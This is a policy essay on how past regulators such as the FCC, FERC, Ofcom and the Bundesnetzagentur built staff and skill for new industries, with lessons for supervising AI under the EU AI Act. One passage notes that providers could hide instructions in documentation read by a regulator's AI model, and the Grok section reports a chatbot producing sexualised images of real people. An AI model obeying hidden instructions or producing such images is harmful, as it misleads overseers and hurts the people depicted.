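Borrowing staff from AI companies is the most tempting kind of secondment, because most of the knowledge is there. It is also the most dangerous, because an engineer who expects to return to a developer has a reason to go easy on it. Hiring people who have left the industry for good, as Britain's Ofcom did for its online safety work, is safer but more expensive.

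### Making the industry pay

Germany will soon provide an unplanned test of whether fee funding helps regulators hire AI specialists. BaFin recovers its costs from the financial firms it supervises, and the bill extended this to its work under the AI Act. The Bundesnetzagentur's AI posts depend on the federal budget, where they compete with the digital ministry's other spending. If BaFin fills its AI posts in 2027 and the Bundesnetzagentur is still waiting for its own, the difference in funding will be the most likely explanation.

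Industry fees help a regulator recruit only if the law also lets it spend the money on staff without annual approval. Fees from regulated companies covered nearly all of the FCC's budget in 2007 and 2008, but Congress still had to approve the spending every year. When Congress was late and the government ran on temporary budgets, the agency had trouble hiring engineers and economists.

A levy on AI is also harder to design than one on banks or phone companies, because the regulator has no list of licensed firms to bill. It could charge for each high-risk system, but providers would then have another reason to argue that their product isn't high-risk. It could charge by turnover, which is easier on start-ups but would mean high fees for large companies that sell only one minor AI product. Fees for particular services, such as approving a test under real conditions, avoid both problems but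 would raise much less money.

### Retraining the staff it has

Utility regulators have moved staff between subjects before. When the FCC needed fewer people to regulate phone tariffs, it transferred some to other areas. It also set up a training programme, FCC University, with basic and advanced courses in communications technology, graduate degrees in engineering, and economics lessons for non-economists. New engineering graduates could get faster promotion while they learned on the job. GAO called these positive steps but found it unclear whether they could fill the gaps that retirements would leave, partly because the FCC did not track its overall progress.

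Retraining works best when the old and new jobs share most of their content. A Bundesnetzagentur inspector who has spent ten years checking radio equipment already knows how manufacturers write a compliance file and what they tend to leave out. Teaching that inspector to read a fairness test, and to ask which groups the company tested on, might take a few months. The inspector would then have the level of competence the AI Act demands, which is understanding, and is unlikely to leave for an AI company.

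A few months' training will not teach the same inspector to design an evaluation. The agency can therefore fill a good part of its 43 posts by retraining staff, and needs to focus its recruitment on perhaps five or ten. If it treats all the posts alike, it will find enough applicants but may still hire nobody who can run a test.

### Letting AI do some of the work

The German bill calls on the authorities to automate their own processes with AI where this is technically possible, economical and trustworthy. The government expects some savings in the medium term but says the agency has to build new competence first. That order is right, because officials can't judge an AI model's summary of an evaluation unless they can judge the evaluation itself.

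AI agents now complete software tasks that used to take a skilled person a day or more, and rerunning a published test on a hiring tool is mostly software work. With such agents, two or three good engineers could plausibly repeat evaluations that would have needed a whole team in 2024. A utility regulator could then reach the second level of competence for ordinary AI systems, though it would still need access to the product and someone able to notice when the agent had tested the wrong thing.

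The agency would also have to protect companies' secrets, so it could not send their files to any outside service without strict safeguards. Companies will also adapt, because a provider that expects an AI model to read its documentation first can write it to get a favorable result, or even hide instructions in it. Officials would need to read a random sample of files themselves to find out how often the model misses something.

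Routine work is the safest place for the agency to start using AI. Sorting complaints and forwarding them to the right authority takes up nearly six of its 43 posts, and mistakes there are easy to correct. If AI did half of that work, it would free more staff time than the two posts that parliament added in June provide.

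## Past expansions that overwhelmed the regulator

Regulators that struggle with a new industry usually ask for more staff. How much that would have helped varied widely across three American cases. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated railways, was also responsible for telephones for 24 years but had no staff assigned only to them, so a small team would have been a large improvement. The Federal Power Commission calculated that even with triple the staff, it would not catch up with its natural gas cases until 2043. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) faced computing in the 1960s and kept the work manageable by leaving most computing unregulated.

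### Telephones at the railway commission

Congress gave the ICC authority over interstate telephone, telegraph and cable companies in the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910. Members added the provision on the floor without having discussed it at a hearing. The ICC could now strike down unreasonable or discriminatory charges, set new ones, prescribe how the companies kept their accounts, and demand reports.

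The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) set up no department to regulate telephone, telegraph and cable companies. Herring and Gross (1936) explain in *Telecommunications* that the bureaus that supervised railways divided the work among themselves. In 24 years the ICC dealt with telephone rates in four cases, telegraph rates in about eight and cable rates in two. None of these cases examined the industry's rates as a whole, and one of the telephone cases turned out to concern service within a single state, over which the ICC had no power.

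Its most durable achievement was a uniform system of accounts. Every company had to record its income and costs under the same headings, so officials could compare companies. Telegraph and cable companies were still using a system from January 1914 when the FCC (1939) reported on its work. But officials could not tell from common headings whether the figures were right or whether a price based on them was fair.

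To judge a price, a regulator needs to know what the company's property is worth and how fast it wears out. In 1920 Congress told the ICC to set depreciation percentages for each class of telephone property. The ICC issued its final order on the principles in 1933 and still had not set the percentages when it lost that responsibility a year later. It never valued the telephone companies' property. It valued the small telegraph companies, but not the two largest, Western Union and Postal Telegraph. When a senator asked why, Commissioner Frank McManamy blamed "the size of the job", according to the hearing record, *Federal Communications Commission* (Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce, 1934).

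The ICC had some excuses. It could not suspend a new rate while it investigated, so customers paid it until somebody complained and won. Interstate traffic was also a small part of the telephone business. Herring and Gross cite a study that found only 1.36 per cent of the Bell System's messages and 9.9 per cent of its operating revenue were interstate. State commissions supervised most of the rest.

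But the ICC also decided 284 applications for telephone mergers after Congress gave it that task in 1920. It could handle telephone business when a company filed an application. It rarely looked for problems on its own, and few customers knew enough about AT&T's costs to bring a good complaint.

A congressional committee concluded in 1934 that federal telephone regulation had been "nominal", mainly because Congress had not given the ICC enough money, according to *The FCC and AT&T Regulation*, part of the online *History of Computer Communications*. Congress then moved telephone and telegraph regulation to a new commission, the FCC.

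### What the telephone investigation found out

The FCC had 233 employees when it began in July 1934 and 442 a year later, according to its *First Annual Report* (1936). Many came from the Federal Radio Commission, which the FCC replaced, and knew radio better than telephone finance. The ICC had never required telephone companies to file all their interstate and foreign charges. Nine days after the FCC's commissioners took office, its Telephone Division ordered every telephone company under its jurisdiction to do so, as a trade newsletter reported in *Commission Girds Itself for Telephone Investigation* (1934).

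In 1935 the FCC began investigating the telephone industry, and above all AT&T's Bell System. Congress eventually provided $1.5 million for the investigation, more than the $1.15 million it had appropriated for the whole commission in the FCC's first year. Paul Walker, the commissioner with experience of telephone regulation, led the investigation. He did not let AT&T call its own witnesses or cross-examine anyone else's, which saved time but gave the company legitimate grounds for complaint.

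The investigators concentrated on dealings inside the Bell System, which state commissions had been unable to get information about. AT&T owned Western Electric, which made equipment for Bell's local telephone companies. If Western Electric overcharged for a switchboard, the local company could recover the cost from its customers, and its profit would still look modest. Comparing telephone companies' accounts would not reveal the overcharge if they all bought from the same supplier, so FCC accountants examined manufacturers' records to find out what the equipment cost to make.

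The FCC also required the larger telephone companies, from 1937, to restate their property at original cost, meaning its cost when it was first put into public service. A company that had bought an old exchange at an inflated price could no longer hide the excess in the value of its plant. According to the FCC's *Fourth Annual Report* (1939), the commission's staff studied the investigation's findings to decide what else in the accounting rules needed changing.

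The investigation achieved less politically. Walker's 1938 report, which Time covered in *Faults Found*, ran to 1,100 pages and proposed a 25 per cent cut in telephone rates and much stronger federal control. AT&T rebutted it point by point and lobbied the other commissioners. The final version of June 1939 was milder, and Congress passed no law in response. The FCC still credited the investigation with saving subscribers about $30 million, 20 times its cost, though it was asking for a larger budget when it gave this figure.

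The FCC soon needed to update what it had learned. During the investigation it had asked about funding for a permanent telephone staff and was told to wait for the results. By 1939 it had new accounting rules but too few accountants in the field to check whether companies followed them, so it often had to accept the companies' own statements, a partial return of the ICC's problem.

The investigation is still the best evidence among these cases that a regulator can learn an unfamiliar industry. It required about four years, its own budget and the power to examine company records. Telephone exchanges stayed in service for decades, so the data remained useful for a while even without enough staff to update them. A four-year study of AI models would mostly describe models no longer in use.

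### A separate case for every gas producer

The Federal Power Commission regulated interstate electricity and gas pipelines. It did not want to regulate the companies that drilled for gas and sold it to the pipelines, and in 1951 it decided that it had no authority to do so. Wisconsin, whose residents were paying for the gas, disagreed, and in *Phillips Petroleum v. Wisconsin* (1954) the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had to regulate the producers' prices too.

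The commission asked for an extra $300,000 to regulate thousands of producers and received $100,000, according to *Report on Regulatory Agencies to the President-Elect* (Landis, 1960). James Landis, a former chairman of two federal regulatory agencies, had reviewed the regulatory system for President-elect Kennedy. He blamed the commission as well as the budget. Bills in Congress would have ended the commission's authority over the producers, and Landis thought it had made little effort with its cases because it hoped the bills would pass. By the time President Eisenhower vetoed one in 1956, the cases had piled up.

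The commission tried to set each producer's prices with the usual utility formula of costs plus a return on investment. This works tolerably for a pipeline, but a driller may pay for several dry holes before finding gas, and one well may produce both oil and gas, so there is no single correct way to decide how much of the cost to assign to the gas. Every producer could argue about this separately. A later stage of the Phillips case alone took 82 days of hearings, with 76 lawyers representing 33 parties. The commission decided it in 1960, twelve years after the proceedings began.

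Most price increases took effect on condition that the producer would refund customers if the commission later found the increases too high. Many producers filed a second increase before the commission had ruled on the first. Landis reported that some $500 million was subject to possible refund, and doubted that households would ever receive their share after four to six years.

In September 1960 the commission announced that it had 2,313 producer rate cases pending and would need 13 years to clear them with its existing staff. It expected another 6,500 to arrive in that time. Even with triple the staff, it said, it could not become current until 2043. These figures fit together if the staff could finish about 176 cases a year:

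- cases arriving each year: 6,500 ÷ 13 = 500
- cases finished each year with triple the staff: 3 × 176 = 528
- yearly reduction in the backlog: 528 − 500 = 28
- time needed to clear it: 2,313 ÷ 28 ≈ 83 years

The backlog would have grown by about 324 cases a year with the existing staff and shrunk very slowly with triple the staff. The date is therefore very sensitive to the assumptions, and with four times the staff the commission would have caught up in about 11 years. The commission also had a motive for making its position look hopeless, since it was about to abandon the method that had produced the backlog. Even so, Congress had refused it $200,000 and was not going to quadruple its staff.

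Many of the cases involved producers too small to matter much. Landis cited Senator Paul Douglas's calculation that exempting producers that sold less than two billion cubic feet a year would remove 4,191 of them from the commission's jurisdiction. Together they had supplied only 9.26 per cent of the gas that interstate pipelines bought in 1953. The commission could have concentrated on the relatively few companies that supplied the rest.

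The Federal Power Commission had also failed to use a faster procedure that it had requested. In 1942 Congress allowed it to define a service area within which a gas company could expand without further permission. Five pipelines applied for service areas that year. Eighteen years later the commission had not ruled on any of them, although its staff had urged it in 1947 to start. Landis considered its record the government's outstanding example of "the breakdown of the administrative process".

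### One price for a whole area

On 28 September 1960 the commission stopped trying to calculate a separate price for each producer and published price ceilings for whole producing areas. It then held a full proceeding for each area, starting with the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico, so one decision covered hundreds of companies. Its staff gathered cost data from many producers and worked out what gas typically cost to find and produce. The commission set a higher ceiling for newly contracted gas from gas wells, to encourage drilling, and a lower one for most other gas.

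Area rates made it possible for the commission to finish its rate cases, because the number of proceedings no longer rose with the number of producers. Regulation was still slow. The Permian proceeding opened in December 1960, the commission decided it in 1965, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1968.

The commission had found a way to decide its cases, but that did not mean it knew the right price. Landis thought the ceilings of 1960 came too late, since they were close to the highest prices then being charged, which had more than doubled in five years. Many economists later made the opposite criticism, arguing that the ceilings were too low by the early 1970s and helped cause that decade's gas shortages. Congress began phasing out the price controls in 1978.

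### The FCC meets the computer

By the mid-1960s, companies were renting time on distant computers over telephone lines, and telephone and telegraph companies also wanted to sell computing. The FCC had to decide whether such services were communications, which it regulated, or a new business it should leave alone.

Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC's common carrier bureau, arranged a series of lectures by engineers for the commissioners. One lecturer was Paul Baran, who had developed the idea of sending data in small packets, which the internet later relied on. The History of Computer Communications also describes Strassburg's October 1966 speech to computer professionals, in which he listed three open questions: who could enter which business, what the lines should cost, and how to protect private information. He wasn't an expert on computers, but he knew that AT&T would resist letting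 customers freely connect computers to its network.

The FCC opened inquiries in 1966, 1976 and 1985. *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) traces how each drew or revised the line between communications and computing.

In its first inquiry, now called Computer I, the FCC sorted computers by their place in the network. It regulated those that routed telephone calls, as part of communications, but not those at the end of the line that did data processing, such as calculating a customer's payroll. Telephone companies could sell data processing only through a separate company, so that they could not use telephone customers' money to undercut their competitors. Some computers did both jobs, for example by carrying messages between a firm's offices and also keeping its stock records. The FCC had to judge each hybrid by its main purpose, and hybrids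 became more common as computers spread through the network.

Computer II therefore sorted services instead of machines. A *basic* service just moved the customer's information from one place to another. An *enhanced* service used computer processing to change the information, added to it, or let the customer interact with stored information. An ordinary telephone call was basic and voicemail was enhanced, even if the same company provided both with the same equipment. The FCC continued to regulate basic services and left enhanced ones largely free of its rules.

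This was a better line, but it too needed exceptions. Speed dialling uses a computer but only helps someone make an ordinary call, so the FCC treated it as an adjunct to basic service. Protocol conversion, which translates between the formats that two computers use, was harder to classify. The customer only wanted the data delivered, but the network changed its form on the way, which made the service enhanced. The FCC's *Amendment of Sections 64.702 of the Commission's Rules and Regulations* (1986), a notice in the third inquiry, contains 26 paragraphs on the nature of protocol processing alone.

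Computer III kept the two categories but let the largest telephone companies offer enhanced services without a separate company if they gave competitors comparable access to their networks. A federal appeals court sent parts of this arrangement back to the FCC in 1990 and again in 1994.

The line kept moving because the technology changed and because companies gained or lost money depending on where the FCC drew it. Congress adopted similar categories in 1996, and the FCC's long dispute over broadband was about which of them applied.

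Even so, the inquiries have a good reputation. Cannon concluded that the FCC may not have "invented the Internet" but certainly contributed to its success. This is plausible because anyone could start an online service without asking the FCC to approve it or its prices, and the telephone company had to sell them the lines they needed. The FCC's staff knew little about software, but they did not have to judge it and could keep regulating the lines, which they understood.

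Cannon worked at the FCC, and it is hard to say how much of the internet's growth came from these rules and how much from cheaper computers or public research money. The approach also suited the FCC's main worry at the time, which was that a telephone monopoly would crush its competitors. The FCC could prevent that by controlling access to the lines. If the danger lies in what an AI model can do, a regulator can't deal with it by supervising only the network.

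### Which of these problems AI supervision shares

Each of the three cases had a different mixture of causes:

| | ICC and telephones | Power Commission and gas | FCC and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many cases | No | Yes, by a wide margin | No, because it left most services alone |
| Wrong method | Partly, because it waited for complaints | Yes, until 1960 | Case-by-case judgement of hybrids failed |
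| Little interest in the new sector | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missing technical knowledge | Yes, on costs and property | Not the main cause | At first, and it sought advice |

AI regulators could be overwhelmed for different reasons depending on whether they supervise the few developers of the most advanced models or the very large number of products built with AI. The European AI Office supervises the developers. Its evaluation unit is small, but the office will not have to rule on separate requests from thousands of companies. It is more likely to lack knowledge, as the ICC did, because its staff have to keep learning how new models behave.

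Knowledge would not be enough. Landis credited the FCC's staff of the 1950s with "considerable technical excellence" and still found that the commission had "drifted, vacillated and stalled" on almost every major question. The commission wasn't overloaded either, since it decided only 32 contested cases in fiscal 1959, all about broadcasting licences. Landis blamed the quality of the commissioners and their procedures. He thought delays at the Securities and Exchange Commission arose partly because commissioners did not understand the problems well enough to settle disagreements among their excellent staff. The same could happen to the Bundesnetzagentur's AI chamber, whose three members are not required to have a background in AI.

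The risk of too many cases falls on national authorities. The Power Commission had to deal with every rate filing, whereas these authorities can choose which products to examine, except where the law requires an answer. German test plans, for example, count as approved if the Bundesnetzagentur has not answered within 30 days. The government's costing gives the agency 9,200 hours a year for these plans, enough to review 230 if each takes 40 hours. Any further plans would go ahead without review, much as the gas price rises took effect, but a refund could not undo the harm a badly designed test had done to someone.

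Simple cases do not need to reach an agency's leaders. In 1958 the field offices of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, closed 88 per cent of unfair-practice cases in an average of 51 days, mostly without a formal complaint. Landis noted that the board did not have the huge backlogs of the other major agencies. An AI authority could settle many complaints this way, for example when a company has forgotten to label a chatbot.

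Senator Douglas's solution of exempting small companies fits AI less well. A gas producer with one per cent of the market could do little more than one per cent of the damage, but a small firm's hiring tool can unfairly reject thousands of people. An AI authority would have to choose its cases by potential harm, which is much harder to measure than cubic feet of gas.

Area rates suggest a more useful method, which is to examine the underlying model. Hundreds of products may depend on the same model, so one good finding about it could save the authorities from discovering the same fault hundreds of times. They would still have to examine individual products, since a model can behave well in one hiring tool and badly in another that gives it different instructions. The Bundesnetzagentur would also need the AI Office's help to examine the model.

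Lack of interest is the easiest of the four causes to overlook, because a regulator can neglect a subject without building up a backlog. The ICC had no backlog of 2,313 telephone cases to draw attention to the problem. The Bundesnetzagentur has gone further than the ICC did with telephones by creating a centre for AI. But if it regularly borrows the centre's three or four people for energy or telecoms work, its published record on AI may look much like the ICC's on telephones, with few complaints, few decisions and no obvious crisis.

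## Past expansions that built new technical skill

The Interstate Commerce Commission learned little about telephones in 24 years, but other regulators have done better with a new industry. FERC, the US energy regulator that replaced the Federal Power Commission in 1977, learned to look for manipulation in energy trading. Britain's Ofcom built an online safety operation of about 450 people. The Bundesnetzagentur has already moved from telecoms and post into energy, rail and online platforms. All three became good at some of their new work, and they generally learned fastest where it resembled their existing work.

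### FERC after the California crisis

FERC inherited the traditional method of setting prices based on a company's costs. During the 1990s it increasingly let gas and electricity companies trade at market prices, and California set up daily power auctions. In the second half of 2000, wholesale prices there rose about tenfold. Rolling blackouts followed in early 2001, and the state's largest utility went bankrupt that April. Enron and other traders had made money by exploiting the auction rules. In one scheme, Enron scheduled power to leave California and return to where it started, and collected a payment for relieving congestion without moving any electricity.

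FERC's staff knew how to examine a utility's costs, but that skill did little to help them spot this kind of trade. In June 2002 GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that FERC had too few people who understood competitive markets, had scattered its market oversight across the agency, and was working with laws written for monopolies. *Gao on Ferc Oversight*, a commentary on the blog Knowledge Problem, pointed out that recruiting was hard because trading firms paid much better.

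FERC announced a new Office of Market Oversight and Investigations in January 2002. It hired a director in April and declared the office open in August with about half its planned staff. A year later, GAO's *Energy Markets* (2003) credited the office with hiring people who had market experience and with a $20 million penalty for anticompetitive behaviour. But it found that the office relied largely on informal arrangements and had few written procedures.

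The office had not decided how closely its own staff would examine electricity trading. The organisations that run regional power markets have their own market monitors, and FERC could leave the daily checks to them. An agency can review the monitors' reports with a few good economists, but to go through the bids itself, it also needs programmers, a large database and the legal authority to collect the data.

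In 2003, FERC lacked some key market information and relied on sources such as energy news services instead, according to Electricity Forum's *FERC lacks data to oversee US power market*. FERC's chairman, Pat Wood, told GAO that the agency's power to collect information had not kept up with changes in the market.

Congress dealt with penalties first, in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which banned manipulation of the wholesale gas and electricity markets and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In January 2006, FERC issued a rule to apply the ban. The agency could now punish manipulation severely, but it still had to detect the violations.

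On 16 February 2012, FERC announced a Division of Analytics and Surveillance, which would start with 35 employees, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter. Two months later, FERC's *Enhancement of Electricity Market Surveillance and Analysis through Ongoing Electronic Delivery* (2012) required the regional market operators to send FERC their market data continuously. FERC got its main data feed more than eleven years after the blackouts and ten years after it opened the oversight office.

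### How a trading screen works

A screen is a program that searches trading data for a suspicious pattern. Staff training slides from FERC (2021) divide manipulation into a tool, a target and a benefiting position. The tool is a trade made to move a price, the target is that price, and the benefiting position is a separate bet that pays off when the price moves.

Suppose a trader sells 100,000 units of gas at 5 cents below the going rate. The sales pull down a published price index by 2 cents, and the trader holds a financial contract on 2 million units that gains when the index falls:

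- loss on the gas: 100,000 × $0.05 = $5,000
- gain on the contract: 2,000,000 × $0.02 = $40,000
- profit: $35,000

Viewed separately, the gas sales look like poor trading and the financial contract looks ordinary. FERC can connect them because it receives gas transactions from a major exchange and daily reports of large traders' financial positions. A screen for this scheme could flag anyone who accounts for a large share of sales at one location, sells below the average price, and holds a big position that gains from a lower index.

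A flag is only weak evidence of wrongdoing. FERC explains that its staff first check whether market conditions explain the trade, and they usually do. For example, a cold spell or a pipeline fault can make an honest trader accept a terrible price. If staff find no such explanation, they investigate further, and the division may refer a suspect to FERC's investigators. According to FERC's *Division of Analytics and Surveillance*, the division also reconstructs complicated trades for the investigators.

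This takes several kinds of specialist. In the slides, a data branch and the IT staff run the computing environment and manage incoming data. Surveillance analysts have to know how a trader could deliberately lose money on some trades to make more on others. FERC did not publish a breakdown of the first 35 posts by profession. To lead the analysts, it chose Lee Ann Watson, who had been deputy director of its investigations division and knew what a case needed.

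### What the JPMorgan settlement proves

In July 2013 JPMorgan's energy trading business agreed to pay $410 million, made up of a $285 million penalty and $125 million in repaid profits. FERC's investigators had concluded that it used 12 manipulative bidding strategies in California and the Midwest between 2010 and 2012. Several relied on "make-whole" payments, which compensate a power plant if the market operator orders it to run and the market price does not cover its costs. JPMorgan offered power so cheaply that the operator scheduled its plants, then collected make-whole payments well above what the plants cost to run.

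The settlement came 17 months after FERC announced the surveillance division, but the market monitors in California and the Midwest had spotted the bidding and referred it to FERC, starting in 2011, before the division existed. The case is therefore better evidence that FERC could understand a very complicated scheme and make a large bank pay for it than that the division's screens could detect one.

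FERC also had to defend its findings in court. In the same month, it ordered Barclays and four of its traders to pay about $488 million for manipulating electricity prices in the western United States. Barclays fought the order, and FERC settled for $105 million in 2017.

Nobody outside FERC can tell how much manipulation the screens miss, because most of the work is confidential and undetected manipulation goes unreported. A screen also finds only the kinds of pattern it was programmed to detect. Even so, FERC went from reading the energy news to analysing trades, a larger gain in technical skill than any in the telephone or gas cases.

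### Ofcom's online safety staff

Ofcom already regulated telecoms, broadcasting, post and the radio spectrum when the British government chose it in 2020 to supervise online platforms. The Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, requires social media, search and pornography services to assess the risk that users will meet illegal content or that children will see harmful content, and to take proportionate steps against it.

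Ofcom started hiring staff to regulate online safety well before it had the powers to do so. In July 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for the British parliament, judged that Ofcom had made a good start. Ofcom then expected to spend £169 million on online safety by March 2025, including £56 million spent by March 2023. The budgets in Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) match this forecast, with £47 million for 2023/24 and £66 million for 2024/25. For 2025/26 the budget was £72.6 million, but the actual cost in the accounts was £88.8 million, probably because the accounts allocate more of Ofcom's shared costs to online safety than the budget does.

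Ofcom could afford this because the law let it keep part of the fees that companies pay to use the radio spectrum. In 2025/26 it spent about £87 million of that money on online safety while it prepared to charge the platforms instead. It could therefore start the new work without waiting for a new levy or taking money from the budget for its telecoms staff. The Bundesnetzagentur has no similar source of money for its AI posts.

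Ofcom recruited senior people from technology companies. Sachin Jogia, its chief technology officer, had worked on Amazon's Alexa, and Gill Whitehead, who led the online safety group when the Act passed, had been at Google. Ofcom still had to use temporary staff in 2024/25 to fill short-term gaps in online safety skills, and it describes the market for cyber, data and AI specialists as difficult. But only 7.6 per cent of its employees left in 2025/26, fewer than in previous years. Median pay, including benefits, was about £66,000, which is too low to attract many engineers from a leading AI company but competitive with much of the British economy.

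Ofcom's technology teams have studied AI search services and ways of detecting deepfakes. A separate group of psychologists and behavioural economists runs controlled trials of platforms' safety features. But most of the research Ofcom buys from outside is about people. In 2025/26 it spent £9.1 million on audience and consumer research and £0.4 million on technological research and spectrum efficiency projects. These figures exclude work by its own staff, but Ofcom is clearly much better equipped to find out what teenagers see online than to analyse how a recommendation algorithm works.

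Ofcom's enforcement record is similarly skewed. In its first year with full powers, it investigated nearly 100 services and imposed 18 fines. More than 80 of the investigations concerned pornography sites. Many of these cases depended on whether a site checked its visitors' ages properly, which an official can learn a good deal about by visiting the site. Ofcom reported that British visits to pornography sites fell by a third after the age checks were introduced, though it was still working out how much of the fall was due to children.

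### The Grok investigation

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it on its own or through an account on X, Musk's social network. Around the start of 2026, users were asking Grok on X to undress people in photographs, including children, and the resulting pictures were spreading on the network. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later.

The Online Safety Act treats the same image differently depending on where Grok makes it. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to one user at a time, does not search the web, and cannot produce pornography. A picture that Grok posts on X falls under the Act because other users can see it. If someone makes an illegal picture in the standalone version and keeps it, Ofcom could not investigate its creation, only whether xAI kept children away from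 pornography.

The telecoms regulator therefore had no power over part of the problem, despite having hundreds of new staff. City AM reported that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, moved two weeks later to bring chatbots under the Act.

Ofcom's investigators sent X legally binding demands for information and also ran their own tests, which Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists as a "behavioural audit" announced on 17 February. Researchers tried out X and Grok on accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, and recorded what happened. The Act also lets Ofcom order a company to run tests, but using an ordinary account has an advantage because the company may not know who is using it.

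This kind of testing shows what a product does for a customer, but it cannot show why Grok produced an undressed image of one person and not of another, or how it would respond to an untested request. Ofcom may not need to know this for this case, because the legal question is whether X assessed the risk, took reasonable steps to stop the images and removed them quickly. Ofcom may be able to learn much of that from X's own documents.

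In October, Ofcom announced that some accounts whose owners had not proved their age could still access pornography on X under certain conditions (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). X fixed the fault at once. The fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation, and Ofcom did not say whether it found the fault through its own tests or the company's records.

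Ofcom then dropped the child protection part of the case to concentrate on illegal content, without deciding whether X had broken the child protection rules. After nine months it had not issued a provisional decision. X had said in January that it had taken measures to stop Grok from making such images, but *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cited a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised pictures, even when the user said that the person had not consented.

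Ofcom's new chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs on 20 October that before he took the job he had heard criticism that the agency was slow and legalistic, and doubts about whether it had the right people (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He replied that Ofcom had spent a year and a half writing the codes it needed before it could enforce anything. Ofcom was also in court that week against Meta, TikTok and X, which he said had sent 50 lawyers. He wanted more resources and perhaps more powers.

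His admission about what Grok had done to produce the images matters more for AI: "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know; it just appeared." Ofcom had by then been preparing for online safety for five years and had published research on deepfakes the previous July. A regulator that learns about new abilities from the news, as Ofcom did here, will have to catch up at the start of each case.

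Ofcom has since begun to examine chatbots without waiting for a scandal. Its *Transparency notice* (2026), published in June, describes tests of ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie, an AI character chat service. Researchers pose as teenagers and as adults, follow a fixed protocol, and record whether the chatbot gives harmful answers and what safety controls it offers. They expected to finish by the end of 2026. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), a page it keeps updating, sets out a separate plan to send queries directly to the programming interfaces of search and generative AI services to see whether the replies could harm children.

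These are simple model evaluations, and a regulator with no AI laboratory designed them. They suit the harm because children will use the same public version of the chatbot as the researchers. The results will depend on how many times the researchers repeat each question, since a chatbot can answer well nine times and badly the tenth. The results may also be out of date once the company releases its next model. These tests couldn't show whether a model with its safeguards removed could break into a company network, but a national authority under the AI Act would be doing quite well if it could test a hiring tool to the same standard.

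### How the Bundesnetzagentur learned energy

The Bundesnetzagentur began in 1998 as a regulator for telecoms and post. Until 2005 Germany had no energy regulator, and associations of network operators and large customers negotiated the terms for using the grid. EU directives from 2003 required a regulator, and a new energy law gave the job to the telecoms agency in July 2005.

The federal agency had to approve the charges of the larger grid operators, while the states remained responsible for the smaller ones. Several states then paid the agency to do their share, an arrangement that the German AI law would also permit. If the agency did not decide within six months of receiving a complete application, the charge counted as approved for a year. In June 2006, eleven months after the law took effect, the agency published its first big decision, which cut the charges requested by the grid company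 Vattenfall by about 18 per cent. The Federal Court of Justice backed most of the agency's approach in 2008.

The agency could move this quickly because it had spent seven years arguing with Deutsche Telekom about what a network costs and what return its owner should earn. Many of its staff were new to grid engineering, but they already knew the financial analysis.

The agency took a harder step in 2009, when it began capping each operator's revenue and comparing operators to find waste. It used two statistical methods. One compares each operator with the lowest-cost operators that do a similar job, and the other also allows for random variation in costs. An operator that scores 90 per cent and has €100 million of costs under its control must cut €10 million over several years. The two methods often produce different scores, as do two ways of measuring capital costs, so the law gives each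 operator the best of its four scores. Outside consultants did much of the original modelling.

Counting only the most favourable result is a sensible way for a regulator to use a measurement it does not fully trust, though customers pay more as a result. An AI authority would find this harder to copy. If four tests of a hiring tool disagreed about whether it discriminated against women, counting only the most favourable one would defeat the purpose of testing.

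The first decisions came quickly, but reviewers at the time were not very impressed. The Monopolies Commission, an independent body that advises the German government on competition, titled its 2007 report on electricity and gas "competition deficits and hesitant regulation" (in translation). The Bundesnetzagentur took even longer to learn to monitor energy traders. An EU law banned manipulation of wholesale energy markets in 2011, traders began reporting their transactions to the EU's energy agency in 2015, and the Bundesnetzagentur announced its first fine for manipulation in 2019.

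### Rail and online platforms

The Bundesnetzagentur took over regulating competition on the railways in January 2006. Deutsche Bahn owned most of the track and most of the trains on it, so the agency had to make sure that rival operators got fair access. The Federal Railway Authority, which had previously dealt with access, still supervised safety. The Bundesnetzagentur therefore had to learn about timetables, train paths and station charges, but not how to judge whether a signalling system was safe.

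For ten years, the agency could only object to track charges, not approve them in advance. The Monopolies Commission repeatedly asked for stronger regulation, and a 2016 law finally required the agency's approval for the charges. The rail staff may have known in 2010 which charges were too high, but they did not have the power to set better ones.

Online platforms were a bigger departure from the agency's earlier work. In May 2024, three months after the EU's deadline, German law made the agency the national coordinator for the Digital Services Act. The coordinator checks whether platforms based in Germany handle complaints properly and disclose what the law requires. It also certifies organisations that report illegal content, whose reports platforms must then prioritise, and handles researchers' applications for access to large platforms' data. The European Commission supervises how the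 largest platforms meet their most important duties, so the agency has rarely had to examine a recommendation algorithm itself.

The agency was well suited to certifying organisations and forwarding complaints, and it approved its first priority reporter within five months. Staffing has gone less well, and the shortage that Moraht reported affects the agency's work on platforms as well as on AI.

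The Bundesnetzagentur's success in learning energy regulation is weak evidence that it will learn to supervise AI. In energy, it used familiar methods and could work from companies' cost accounts. Its AI work, like its platform work, is short of staff positions and depends on the European Commission for the largest companies.

### Which conditions mattered

A crisis can speed up a regulator's funding and legislation, but so can a deadline in a directive. FERC learned after a disaster, but the crisis alone gave it only an understaffed office with poor data, and Congress took more than four years to add serious penalties. The Bundesnetzagentur entered energy and rail without a disaster, because of EU law and the structure of the German railways. In Britain, concern about harm to children online had built up over years.

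These regulators also needed new legal powers. FERC needed the 2005 penalties to make manipulation expensive, the rail regulators waited ten years for control over charges, and Ofcom could not investigate images made in the standalone Grok app. Legal powers also helped these agencies learn, because companies hand over records to an agency that can fine them.

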